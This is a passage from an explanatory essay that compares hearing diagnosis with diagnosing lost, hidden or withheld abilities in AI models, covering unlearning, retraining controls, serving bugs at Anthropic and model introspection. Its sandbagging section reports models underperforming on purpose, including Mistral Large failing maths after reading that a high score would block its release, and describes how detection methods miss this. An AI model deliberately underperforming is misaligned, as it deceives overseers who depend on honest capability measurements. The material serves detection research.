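| After slow erosion | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | Wrong |

In the second row the model gives a wrong answer but still ranks the right one above its rival from set A, so the fact has survived. In the last row the rival ranks higher, and the fact is gone. The shift reverses because models contain a normalization step that rescales their internal signals to a fixed overall size. A large shared shift therefore leaves less of the signal for the details of each fact, including the new facts, so training removes the shift once the model has begun to learn those details.

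Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the shared shift inside a model trained on the invented facts, and the collapse disappeared. In a language model that already had ordinary training, removing a single direction from each change to the weights restored old facts. But when the new answers resembled those of both old sets, the model only forgot slowly and steadily, with no collapse and no recovery.

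A developer who tested the model during the collapse would greatly overestimate the damage, and one who tested it after the recovery might think nothing had happened, although its knowledge of some facts had already begun to erode. An audiologist would face much the same problem with the mice whose hearing thresholds recovered after loud noise but whose lost synapses did not return.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

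Developers sometimes want a model to lose knowledge, such as private information or knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge while leaving the rest intact. It is a useful test case because researchers know what the model used to know and can check whether that knowledge is still there.

In part of *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested unlearning on harmless facts, the years of major twentieth-century events. They split the questions into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. Then they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing when one event took place doesn't reveal the exact year of another, so a correct answer in the fifth group had to come from something left in the weights.

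They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

If the original model scores 75% and the unlearned model scores 68%, the recovery rate is 91%. A rate of zero would be very unlikely even if the facts were completely gone, because the questions are multiple choice. A model guessing among four options would score 25% on average, which is a recovery rate of 33% against the original's 75%.

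For facts the model had learned in its original training, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tested, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. To check that retraining could recover knowledge they had deliberately hidden, they taught a model invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the facts in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others.

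The method doesn't always show that knowledge has survived. When the model had learned invented birthdays in a separate round of fine-tuning, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Accuracy after retraining must therefore also have been below 35%, which is not far from guessing. The model may really have lost those birthdays, although Deeb and Roger point out that retraining could also fail if each fact was hidden in a different place.

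Other studies have also found that abilities are often hidden rather than lost. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on models that sort inputs into classes. Most methods reduced accuracy on the unwanted class to near zero, often exactly zero, yet the researchers could restore much of it from the models' internal signals. One method that reset whole layers left nothing to restore. However, a powerful enough test can make any model appear to have a hidden ability. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, cites a technique for extracting facts that also produced facts the model had never seen.

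### Uncovering a skill or teaching it again

The main objection to using training as a bypass is that training can also teach a model new abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would never have produced on its own. Bone vibration doesn't have this problem because it can't grow new hair cells.

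Invented facts largely avoid the objection, because learning some of them doesn't help with the others. Deeb and Roger confirmed this by giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its best score on the birthdays left out of the retraining was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But practice at a skill carries over to new problems. A model that trains on a hundred long divisions will get better at the next hundred whether or not it could divide before. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method therefore can't test the unlearning of a skill such as coding.

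The answer to the objection is a control: give the same training to a model that never had the skill, and see how much faster the suspect model improves. Suppose that the reference copy scores 80% and that three damaged copies, A, B and C, all score 20%, as does the control. A developer trains each on the same examples and tests it on new problems. These are invented results:

| Training examples | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | Control |
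|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 22% | 45% | 22% |
| 100 | 77% | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Ten examples raise the control by 2 points and copy A by 45. Teaching can account for about 2 of those 45 points, so most of A's ability was still in its weights. The control needs 1,000 examples to reach 60%, while A needs fewer than ten. Copy B's scores follow the control's throughout, so it has lost the skill. Copy C jumps to 45% and then improves slowly, which suggests that a bit under half of its 60-point loss was blocked ability and the rest was lost ability. By 10,000 examples all the copies score about the same, so a developer who tested only then couldn't tell why each one had failed.

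Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran a comparison of this kind. They trained small models to predict moves in chess games. A player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must deal with the threat at once. Some models learned to respond to check and then lost the skill, either because the researchers stopped training it or because they applied unlearning. Others saw the same games but were never trained on the replies to check.

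The researchers then trained both kinds of model on replies to check. Starting from the same score, the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training as those that had once had it. The difference also appeared when the researchers supplied only a tenth of the training on replies to check. Of the 52 models that had once had the skill, 51 reached the target, though 26 were already at it when that training resumed. Only 5 of the 13 models that had never had the skill reached the target.

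One result is hard to explain as teaching the models the skill. Some models had unlearned it through training in reverse, which pushes a model away from the right answers. After 12 steps of ordinary training with no replies to check, their score for avoiding illegal moves rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores of models that had never been taught the skill changed by less than 0.03.

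Fast learning alone is weak evidence that a skill was blocked rather than lost, though. The most advanced chess models that had never been taught the skill learned it with less than 1% of the training a brand-new model would have needed, or 3 to 8% counting a short warm-up. They had already learned most of what they needed from the rest of the game. The training they needed kept falling as the models improved, so the control has to be about as capable as the model being tested. An early version of the same model would learn too slowly as a control, making a lost skill look blocked.

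Developers rarely have a matched control, because making one means training a whole model without the skill. Teaching the tested model an invented rule of equal difficulty and comparing the learning speeds would be easier, but Marosi and Antal's results suggest that this comparison would be misleading. Even their models that had never been taught the real rule learned it 2.4 to 16 times faster than an invented one, which overlaps heavily with the 5 to 20 times they found for models that were relearning it.

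The proper control can also be inconclusive. In models trained on web text, the researchers tried to remove the rule that a verb must agree with its subject. The never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much training as the others, which in some cases is no difference. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal measure for distinguishing teaching an ability from uncovering one, which might eventually reduce the need for a control.

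### How clinics expose a feigned hearing loss

A withheld ability is harder to diagnose because the subject's answers can't be trusted. Audiologists meet this problem in patients who pretend to be deaf, perhaps to claim compensation. They use tests in which a pretender has to work out how a deaf person would respond, and often gets it wrong.

The simplest sign of feigned hearing loss is a mismatch between the patient's tone and speech thresholds, which should roughly agree. Someone who is pretending has to pick a loudness at which to start responding and use it for both pure tones and speech, which is hard to do by ear because the two sound so different.

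The Stenger test catches people who pretend to be deaf in one ear. When the same tone reaches both ears at once but is clearly louder in one, a listener hears it only in that ear. Suppose a patient has a threshold of 5 dB in the right ear and claims one of 60 dB in the left. The tester plays the same tone to both ears at once, at 15 dB in the right and 50 dB in the left.

If the left ear is as deaf as the patient claims, the patient hears only the tone in the right ear and presses the button. If the left ear is normal, the patient hears only a fairly loud tone on the left and doesn't press the button, to keep up the pretence. This exposes the pretence, because the tone in the right ear was loud enough to hear on its own. The tester can also roughly estimate the left ear's true threshold by finding the quietest tone in that ear that stops the patient from responding.

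It is hard to see how to build a Stenger test for a language model. The test works because the louder of two tones hides the quieter one from the listener, but a model processes its whole prompt, and no part of a question hides another in a comparable way.

Scores below chance are easier to transfer to AI systems. Suppose that in each of 100 trials, a tester plays a tone in one of two intervals and asks the patient which one. A patient who hears nothing will get about 50 right and has about a 1 in 570 chance of getting 35 or fewer. A patient who scores that low has almost certainly heard the tones and chosen the wrong interval on purpose. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), such a low score is strong evidence but rare, so the test will miss most people who fake hearing loss.

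### Looking for sandbagging

Cacioli tried the below-chance test on three small language models, telling each to underperform deliberately on 500 questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 scores, one for each model in each subject, was significantly below that, and the lowest was 15.6%. Ten options also leave little room below chance. To meet Cacioli's strict standard for below-chance performance, a model had to get about 30 or fewer of the 500 questions right, when guessing would give 50.

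Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. But when Cacioli told them to choose the least likely answer, their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3%. They could avoid right answers when told exactly how, so the failure was in how they interpreted the first instruction.

The third model, Llama-3-8B, did comply, but largely by favouring certain letters regardless of what the options said. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) moved the options to different letters. When told to underperform, Llama chose E about half the time in either order. It got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Someone with no access to the weights could spot such a pattern, but so far it has appeared in one small model under one blunt instruction. Other unusual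 prompts might also produce it, and Cacioli doubts that more capable models would sandbag so crudely.

Noise injection requires permission to change the weights. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that small random changes to the weights should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform before they disrupt the ability itself. They tested each model at 100 strengths of noise with five different random patterns, and calculated

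improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Honest models usually had ratios a little above 1, as chance would produce, because the best of 500 noisy scores tends to beat the original. Sandbagging models had much higher ratios. Mistral-7B's ratio on a general knowledge test was 1.06 when it answered normally and 1.52 when the researchers had told it to underperform. A simple classifier using only this ratio labelled 96.2% of cases correctly, including cases from models it had not been trained on.

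The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights. The researchers let it come across a note implying that a high score in mathematics would prevent its release, but did not tell it to underperform. The model got two-thirds of 30 school problems right, and its written reasoning mentioned the note as a reason to fail. Two noisy versions got all 30 right.

These results looked promising, but a later blind trial was discouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organizers verify that the ability was there. An opposing team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

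In the first phase, the detecting team had 160 hours and could not train the models. They relied mostly on reading answers and trying different prompts, and judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and cleared one of the two that were sandbagging. Some prompts raised scores, but they did so in honest models too, so a rise was weak evidence of sandbagging. Measurements of the models' internal activity would have been somewhat more accurate, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

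In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. They still got only two of five right, fewer than coin tosses would average. The training itself worked well. They took a problem that a model had failed, trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model, and tested it again. This fully restored the scores of one sandbagging model, which they then identified. They ran out of time to try it on the task where the other model was sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 points.

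That rise was too large to come only from what the model had withheld, because the password raised its score by just 13 points. Training on one example must have improved the model in other ways. It also raised an honest model's score on a hard science test by 10 points, and did the same on a reasoning test for a small model that the team knew to be honest. Any rule strict enough to clear those two models would have risked missing a small amount of real sandbagging.

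Taylor and colleagues also tried noise injection after the trial. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the two models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were performing normally, and the ranges overlapped a lot. In models that the researchers had simply told to underperform, the ratio was typically around 2. Tice and colleagues had found large ratios in two models with passwords, so how well the method works may depend on the task and on how a model came to underperform. There are too few models of this kind to estimate a reliable success rate.

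Removing sandbagging seems easier than proving it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do a little training on examples of the test task before they measure an ability, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives two conditions under which this should work: the model has to underperform on the training examples as well as on the test, and better answers have to score higher in training. The second condition may fail if a model can do the task better than the people who write or mark the examples, and training it to copy them could then leave its best work hidden.

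### Which cases can a tester separate now?

The answer depends mainly on what the tester can do to the model.

| Access | Has the model lost the ability? | Is it blocked or withheld? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers only | A tester can show that it survives, if some prompt brings it back, but can't show that it has gone | Only crude sandbagging shows |
| Permission to train the model | Often clear for separate facts; for skills, clear only with a matched control | Brief training can restore either |
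| Permission to alter the weights directly | Noise sometimes brings back a withheld ability | Noise may give a clue, but not a reliable one |

It is easiest to tell whether an ability is lost or has survived, at least for facts. Telling a blocked ability from a withheld one is much harder, because the same brief training can restore both. Taylor's organizers could not verify that an honest model had lost an ability, so they had to exclude honest models that had got more than five percentage points worse on any test in the trial, in case those models had learned to underperform. A developer investigating real damage can't do the same, because the models that got worse are the ones that need investigating.

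Unlike Taylor's detecting team, the developer knows what happened to the model. If the reference copy scores 80% and a 4-bit version scores 40%, sandbagging is an unlikely explanation, since rounding the weights gives a model no new reason to hold back. Sandbagging is more plausible after fine-tuning, particularly if the training data rewarded poor answers to some kinds of question. But a comparison with the reference copy will miss an ability that both copies withhold.

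Quantization also resembles noise injection, because it rounds the model's weights. If the original model is sandbagging, quantization might disrupt that and raise the score. A quantized copy that does much better than the original on one kind of task is therefore worth investigating, although a lucky run or a fault in the original's serving software would usually be more likely.

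## How much are reports from patients, users and models worth?

People usually go for a hearing test because they or their families have noticed a problem. AI developers also learn of many faults from users first. Such reports can arrive before any test has found a fault. But some people with normal audiograms complain about their hearing, some users complain about models that haven't changed, and many people with measurable hearing loss report no difficulty.

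### Hearing trouble with a normal audiogram

About a quarter of American adults report trouble hearing, according to the National Academies' *Measuring Meaningful Outcomes for Adult Hearing Health Interventions* (2025). Some of them have normal audiograms, but estimates of how many vary a lot, partly because researchers define "normal" differently and study different groups.

*Self-Reported Hearing Difficulties Among Adults With Normal Audiograms* (2015) defined normal hearing strictly, as thresholds below 20 dB at seven frequencies in both ears. Of the 682 people who met this definition, 12% reported difficulty hearing. *Discrepancy between self-assessed hearing status and measured audiometric evaluation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2017) used a looser definition, an average threshold below 25 dB in the better ear. Of the nearly 16,000 Koreans who met it, 7.7% reported difficulty. In an American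 national survey, the figure was 10 to 15%, according to the trade magazine Hearing Review (2018).

The share of people who have normal thresholds but feel they hear badly is much higher among those who have gone to a clinic. *Bottom-up and top-down neural signatures of disordered multi-talker speech perception* (Parthasarathy, Hancock and colleagues, 2020) draws on the records of 106,787 patients at a Boston hospital. About 19% had normal thresholds, and 45% of those, or roughly one patient in twelve overall, had come mainly because they felt they were hearing badly. *A data-driven approach to identify a rapid screener for auditory processing disorder* (Cancel, McHaney and colleagues, 2023) reports a figure of about 7% of all patients in eight Pittsburgh clinics. The clinics gave these patients handouts and advice on communicating.

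### How well do reports agree with audiograms?

The agreement is moderate. Feltner, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Hearing Loss in Older Adults*, pooled studies that compared screening methods with audiograms:

| Method | Loss to be detected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about hearing | Mild | 66% | 76% |
| One question about hearing | Moderate | 80% | 74% |
| Short questionnaire | Moderate | 68% | 78% |

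The questionnaire did no better overall than the single question. Tsimpida, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Self-reported Measures of Hearing With an Objective Audiometric Measure*, found similar accuracy in 8,529 English people aged 50 to 89. Of those who failed a test with a handheld device, 70% had reported difficulty hearing, but only 45% of the people who reported difficulty failed the test. The 45% figure understates how many complaints were justified, because people failed only if they missed a 35 dB tone at 3,000 Hz in their better ear. Someone with one deaf ear and one good ear would have passed.

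People overlook a real hearing loss more often than they imagine one. In the Korean survey, 66% of people with a mild loss and 33% of those with a moderate or severe one said they had no difficulty. *Retrocochlear Auditory Dysfunctions (RADs) and Their Treatment* cites a study in which 68.5% of 1,373 people with a measured loss called their hearing good. According to the National Academies, people often don't notice mild loss because it develops over years, and some are reluctant to admit it.

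All these figures use the audiogram as the standard, but it misses several kinds of damage, so a complaint counted as a false alarm may be correct. Parthasarathy and colleagues asked 23 young and middle-aged listeners with normal audiograms to pick out four digits spoken by one voice while two others talked over it. Listeners who reported more trouble when several people were talking did worse (a correlation of 0.46), so their reports accounted for about a fifth of the variation in performance.

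The 2015 study of 682 people found no such link. Those who reported difficulty recognized words as well as the others did, even with a competing message. The study was much larger, but its word test may have been easier than following digits among three voices. Complaints probably contain some information that the audiogram lacks, but not much.

### Other causes of a complaint

A complaint is weak evidence of where the fault is. When the audiogram is normal, synaptopathy is one of many possible causes. In the 2015 study, people who reported difficulty were more likely to have used firearms or had loud hobbies, which fits damage to the ear. They also had about twice the odds of reporting numbness or tingling and 2.4 times the odds of symptoms of depression. Kim and colleagues found that people under severe stress were more likely to rate their hearing as worse than their audiogram. These links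 don't show which came first. Depression might make listening harder, or years of struggling to follow conversations might make someone depressed.

Attention, memory, emotion and learning also affect listening, as *Traits of Developmental Disorders in Adults With Listening Difficulties* notes. Audiologists diagnose auditory processing disorder when the trouble seems to lie in how the brain handles sound. The Pittsburgh clinics tested only 47 adults for it in five years; 24 met the criteria and another nine had some abnormal results. Clinicians chose whom to test, so the disorder is probably less common among all adults who report trouble listening.

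### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

Like these patients, users of AI models are often right that something is wrong but can't see the cause. Two incidents at Anthropic illustrate this. The company described both in unusual detail, and most of what follows is its own account, since only Anthropic had the records.

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames three overlapping bugs:

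| Bug | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | 4 to 16 September |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, broken code | 2 September |
| Error in choosing tokens | 25–26 August | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | 4 and 12 September |

The first bug sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. The share then rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same servers.

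The history of the third bug began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that some chips occasionally dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. That exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Whether the bug appeared depended on things like how many requests a chip was handling at once and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

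Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, because the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic's evaluations had not picked up what users were reporting, which the company attributes to noisy tests, Claude's frequent recovery from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules that limit which conversations engineers can read. It finished correcting the routing on its own service and Google's cloud six weeks after the first bug appeared.

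An average can easily hide such a fault. Suppose the wrong server cut Sonnet 4's success on some test from 60% to 40%. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall score would fall by 0.16 points. If 16% were affected, it would fall by 3.2 points, about half of the smallest change that LiveNerf's daily panel could reliably detect a year later. But a user whose requests all went to the wrong server would see the full 20-point drop. For a fault like this, a few detailed reports from badly affected users can be better evidence than a large evaluation of the whole service.

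Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous testing on the live service, and better tools for investigating user feedback while preserving privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Users complained again the next spring, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes.

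On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent answers with much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save computation when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The bug had passed human and software reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal changes then made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week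 to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

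InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that Anthropic's evaluations caught none of the three problems. That is accurate for the second and third but seems unfair for the first, since the tests did show a decline in performance and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic gave. An audit like this is worth far more than a general impression because it counts specific behaviours and compares them over time.

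This time Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to use more gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable. Its 2025 promises had not prevented the second incident, perhaps because they focused on the servers, while the new faults were in the program between the user and the model.

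### A healthy model behind a faulty product

The weights did not change in either incident, so both were serving faults, if a deliberate but mistaken setting counts as one. They were more like wax in the ear canal than damage to the cochlea.

The comparison with wax is inexact. Wax weakens the sound going in, and the deletion of Claude's reasoning similarly affected the model's input. But the error in choosing tokens came after the model had calculated its probabilities, so it was more like a faulty response button in a hearing test.

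The comparison suggests a useful test, because customers can often reach a model by a second route, much as bone vibration reaches the cochlea. If the model does badly by one route and normally by another, it has not lost the ability. The 2026 faults did not affect Anthropic's API, the connection through which other companies' software uses Claude. A customer could have sent the same programming task through the API and an affected product, with the same effort setting, and compared the results. In 2025, two of the three bugs did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

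Complaints alone could hardly have identified these causes. Users who reported that Claude Code had grown shallow in mid-March, that sessions kept forgetting things in early April, or that answers were curt on 18 April were describing real but different faults. Other users saw nothing wrong. The combined reports looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and unfounded complaints would have looked the same.

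### Complaints about models that have not changed

Waves of unfounded complaints do seem to happen. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the 2025 fault notable because complaints about degraded models often turn out to be mistaken. LiveNerf found no decline in Claude Opus 5.5 over 30 days. The tracking site AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* (2026) runs three detectors on each of 25 models, and on 8 November 2026 it reported that none of the 75 had fired. However, its detectors respond only to a sustained fall, and the Opus 4.1 fault of August 2025, which lasted 56.5 hours, might have been too short to trigger them.

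People sometimes complain about unchanged models because they have come to expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, call a tie, or say both are bad. All the models compared were fixed versions.

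For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every one. People had become harder to satisfy. They had not become careless or lost the ability to tell good answers from bad, because the stronger model in a pair still won about as often in 2024.

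Individual voters also grew harsher, by 1.9 points a month, so changes in who was voting don't explain this. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, which is imperfect because several people can share one. A more serious possibility is that the questions became harder. The researchers adjusted for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty labels, but the data did not include the prompts themselves, so harder questions may still account for some of the change.

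General opinion is an even worse guide to whether a model has a fault. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) classified Reddit posts about AI models up to December 2025 and found 38% negative and 20% positive. The negative share of posts about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27% over two years. The 2025 bugs occurred during that period, so someone watching only the long-term trend would have missed them.

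Unexplained complaints can be accurate. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested three models on four dates about two weeks apart, with identical settings. The gap in accuracy between low and high reasoning effort varied from date to date, mostly because accuracy at low effort changed. A user who noticed a bad week at low effort might have been right, even if no company announced a fault.

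### What does a rise in complaints show?

The value of a report about an AI system depends on how common real faults are, much as the value of a patient's report depends on how common hearing loss is. In the English study, 27% of people had a measured loss, and 45% of those who reported difficulty had one. If reports had the same sensitivity and specificity in a younger group where only 5% had a loss, 11% of those who reported difficulty would have one.

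For a model, let b be the share of weeks in which there is a real fault. Let h be the chance that complaints rise in such a week, and a the chance that they rise in a week without one. Then

P(fault, given a rise in complaints) = hb / (hb + a(1 − b))

Suppose that complaints rise in 80% of the weeks with a fault and 20% of the weeks without. Suppose also that users report one very specific symptom, such as Thai characters in an English answer, in 10% of the weeks with a fault and 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented:

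| Weeks with a real fault | Chance of a fault after a general rise in complaints | Chance of a fault after reports of the specific symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 67% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% |
| 30% | 63% | 98% |

If faults are rare, a general rise in complaints is usually a false alarm. Even then, the specific symptom is strong evidence of a fault, because it hardly ever appears without one. Its absence is only weak evidence that there is no fault, because it appears in few of the weeks that have one.

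The true base rate of faults is uncertain, but for Claude it was not tiny. Anthropic's two accounts describe roughly 80 days with at least one live fault in the year from 5 August 2025, which is more than a fifth of the year. On many of those days the fault affected very few requests, so the rate of serious faults was lower. Other companies may simply have published less about their faults.

Rising expectations raise a, which makes complaints weaker evidence of a fault. If complaints rose in 40% of the weeks without a fault instead of 20%, the middle row's 31% would drop to 18%. Chen and colleagues partly corrected for rising expectations by using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month, then subtracting that amount. This reduced the average monthly rise for a model from 1.40 points to 0.19. A company could do the same with complaints by having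 some users rate answers from a frozen reference copy, without telling them which copy they were rating.

A rise in complaints may be worth investigating even if it is probably a false alarm. If the chance of real damage is 8%, a developer who can rerun the reference copy in an hour should do so, because missing the damage could leave users with a worse product for weeks, as happened at Anthropic. Withdrawing a release on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

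### Can a model report its own loss?

Asking a model what it can do will reveal damage only if the damage also lowers the model's estimate of its abilities.

The evidence that models can predict their own success is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they were more likely to complete. On long tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Examples of their own earlier failures made some models more realistic but not others.

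A model's ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones is not enough to reveal damage. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, and predicts exactly those rates. Damage then lowers its real success rates to 85% and 35%, but its predictions stay the same. They still correctly rank the hard questions as harder. On an even mixture of the two, however, the model predicts a score of 80% and gets 60%, so its self-report would miss a 20-point loss.

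Some experiments suggest that a model's description of itself can change when the model does. In *Looking Inward*, from 2024, Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, for example whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour by further training, its predictions changed to match. Self-prediction worked for simple behaviours but failed on more complex tasks.

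Betley, Bao and colleagues found something similar in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to make risky choices or write insecure code, and the models could then describe these habits even though the training data never described them. That is encouraging for developers who worry about what fine-tuning has done, but a lost skill may be harder for a model to report than a new habit. A model that has forgotten some chemistry may be unable to tell its wrong answers from right ones.

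Other results are less favourable. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared what models said about sentences with the probabilities they assigned to them. It found no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities, because a model's answers revealed no more about them than a similar model's answers did.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also from 2025. Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's calculations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. So models can sometimes report a change inside themselves, but Opus 4.1 usually failed to. Newer models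 may do better, but noticing that something is missing could be harder than noticing something extra.

None of these five experiments tested whether a quantized or pruned copy predicts that it will do worse than the original, which is what a developer most needs to know. A simple test would be to ask both copies to predict their success on the same questions, have both attempt them, and check whether the damaged copy's predictions fell as far as its score.

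A model's reports would probably often miss damage to its abilities. People with gradual hearing loss can remember how things used to sound, yet two-thirds of those with a mild loss report no difficulty. An altered copy of a model has no memory of having been the reference copy. Its information about its abilities comes largely from training, and rounding its weights doesn't update that information. It also can't detect many serving faults, since nothing in a request shows that the request has reached the wrong server. In the 2026 incident, the bug deleted the reasoning Claude would have needed to detect that something was missing.

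A model that is sandbagging could also lie about its abilities. For ordinary damage, though, self-reports take little effort to collect, and an unexpected drop in confidence on one kind of task would be a good reason to test that task first.

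## Can the damage be located inside the model?

Patients often don't notice a hearing loss, and newborns can't report one, so audiologists also use measurements that need no response from the patient. Together, these measurements can show roughly where between the ear and the brain a fault lies. A damaged model probably also fails to detect its own damage. Its developer can measure far more inside it than an audiologist can inside an ear, but the measurements are harder to interpret.

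### Recording the ear and the nerve

Working outer hair cells produce faint sounds called otoacoustic emissions. To record them, the tester seals a probe with a loudspeaker and a microphone into the ear canal. In one common version, the loudspeaker plays two tones with frequencies f₁ and f₂. Because outer hair cells amplify soft sounds more than loud ones, they distort the mixture and create extra tones, the strongest of which is usually at

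2f₁ − f₂

Tones of 3,300 and 4,000 Hz, for example, create one at 2,600 Hz. It travels back out through the middle ear to the microphone.

If emissions are present, the outer hair cells for those pitches are working, but if they are absent, the cause may lie outside those cells. Fluid in the middle ear usually abolishes emissions, since the sound has to cross the middle ear on the way in and on the way out. *The Cross-Check Principle in Pediatric Audiometry – Forty Years Later* (Hayes, 2015) adds that emissions typically disappear once a cochlear loss exceeds about 30 to 40 dB, so they can't distinguish a moderate loss from a profound one.

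The auditory brainstem response is the electrical activity that a sound sets off in the hearing nerve and the lower part of the brain. Electrodes on the scalp pick it up, even from a sleeping baby. The response is so small that the tester must average the recordings from thousands of clicks. Suppose it is 0.5 microvolts high and unrelated brain activity varies by 10 microvolts. Averaging N recordings shrinks the unrelated activity by the square root of N, so 2,000 clicks would reduce it to about 0.22 microvolts, less than half the size of the response. The averaged recording is a curve with several peaks, and the first reflects the summed activity of the nerve.

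Averaging works only if the nerve fibres fire at the same moment after every click. If their timing varies, the peaks from some clicks cancel the troughs from others and the average is nearly flat. The nerve may therefore be firing even when the recording is flat.

### Auditory neuropathy

In 1996 Arnold Starr and colleagues described ten patients with a condition they called auditory neuropathy. According to *Human Cochlear Histopathology Reflects Clinical Signatures of Primary Neural Degeneration* (Sagers, Landegger and colleagues, 2017), the patients' outer hair cells appeared to work normally, but their brainstem responses were absent or badly distorted. They also lacked the reflex that tightens the middle-ear muscle, and they understood speech much worse than expected from their hearing thresholds.

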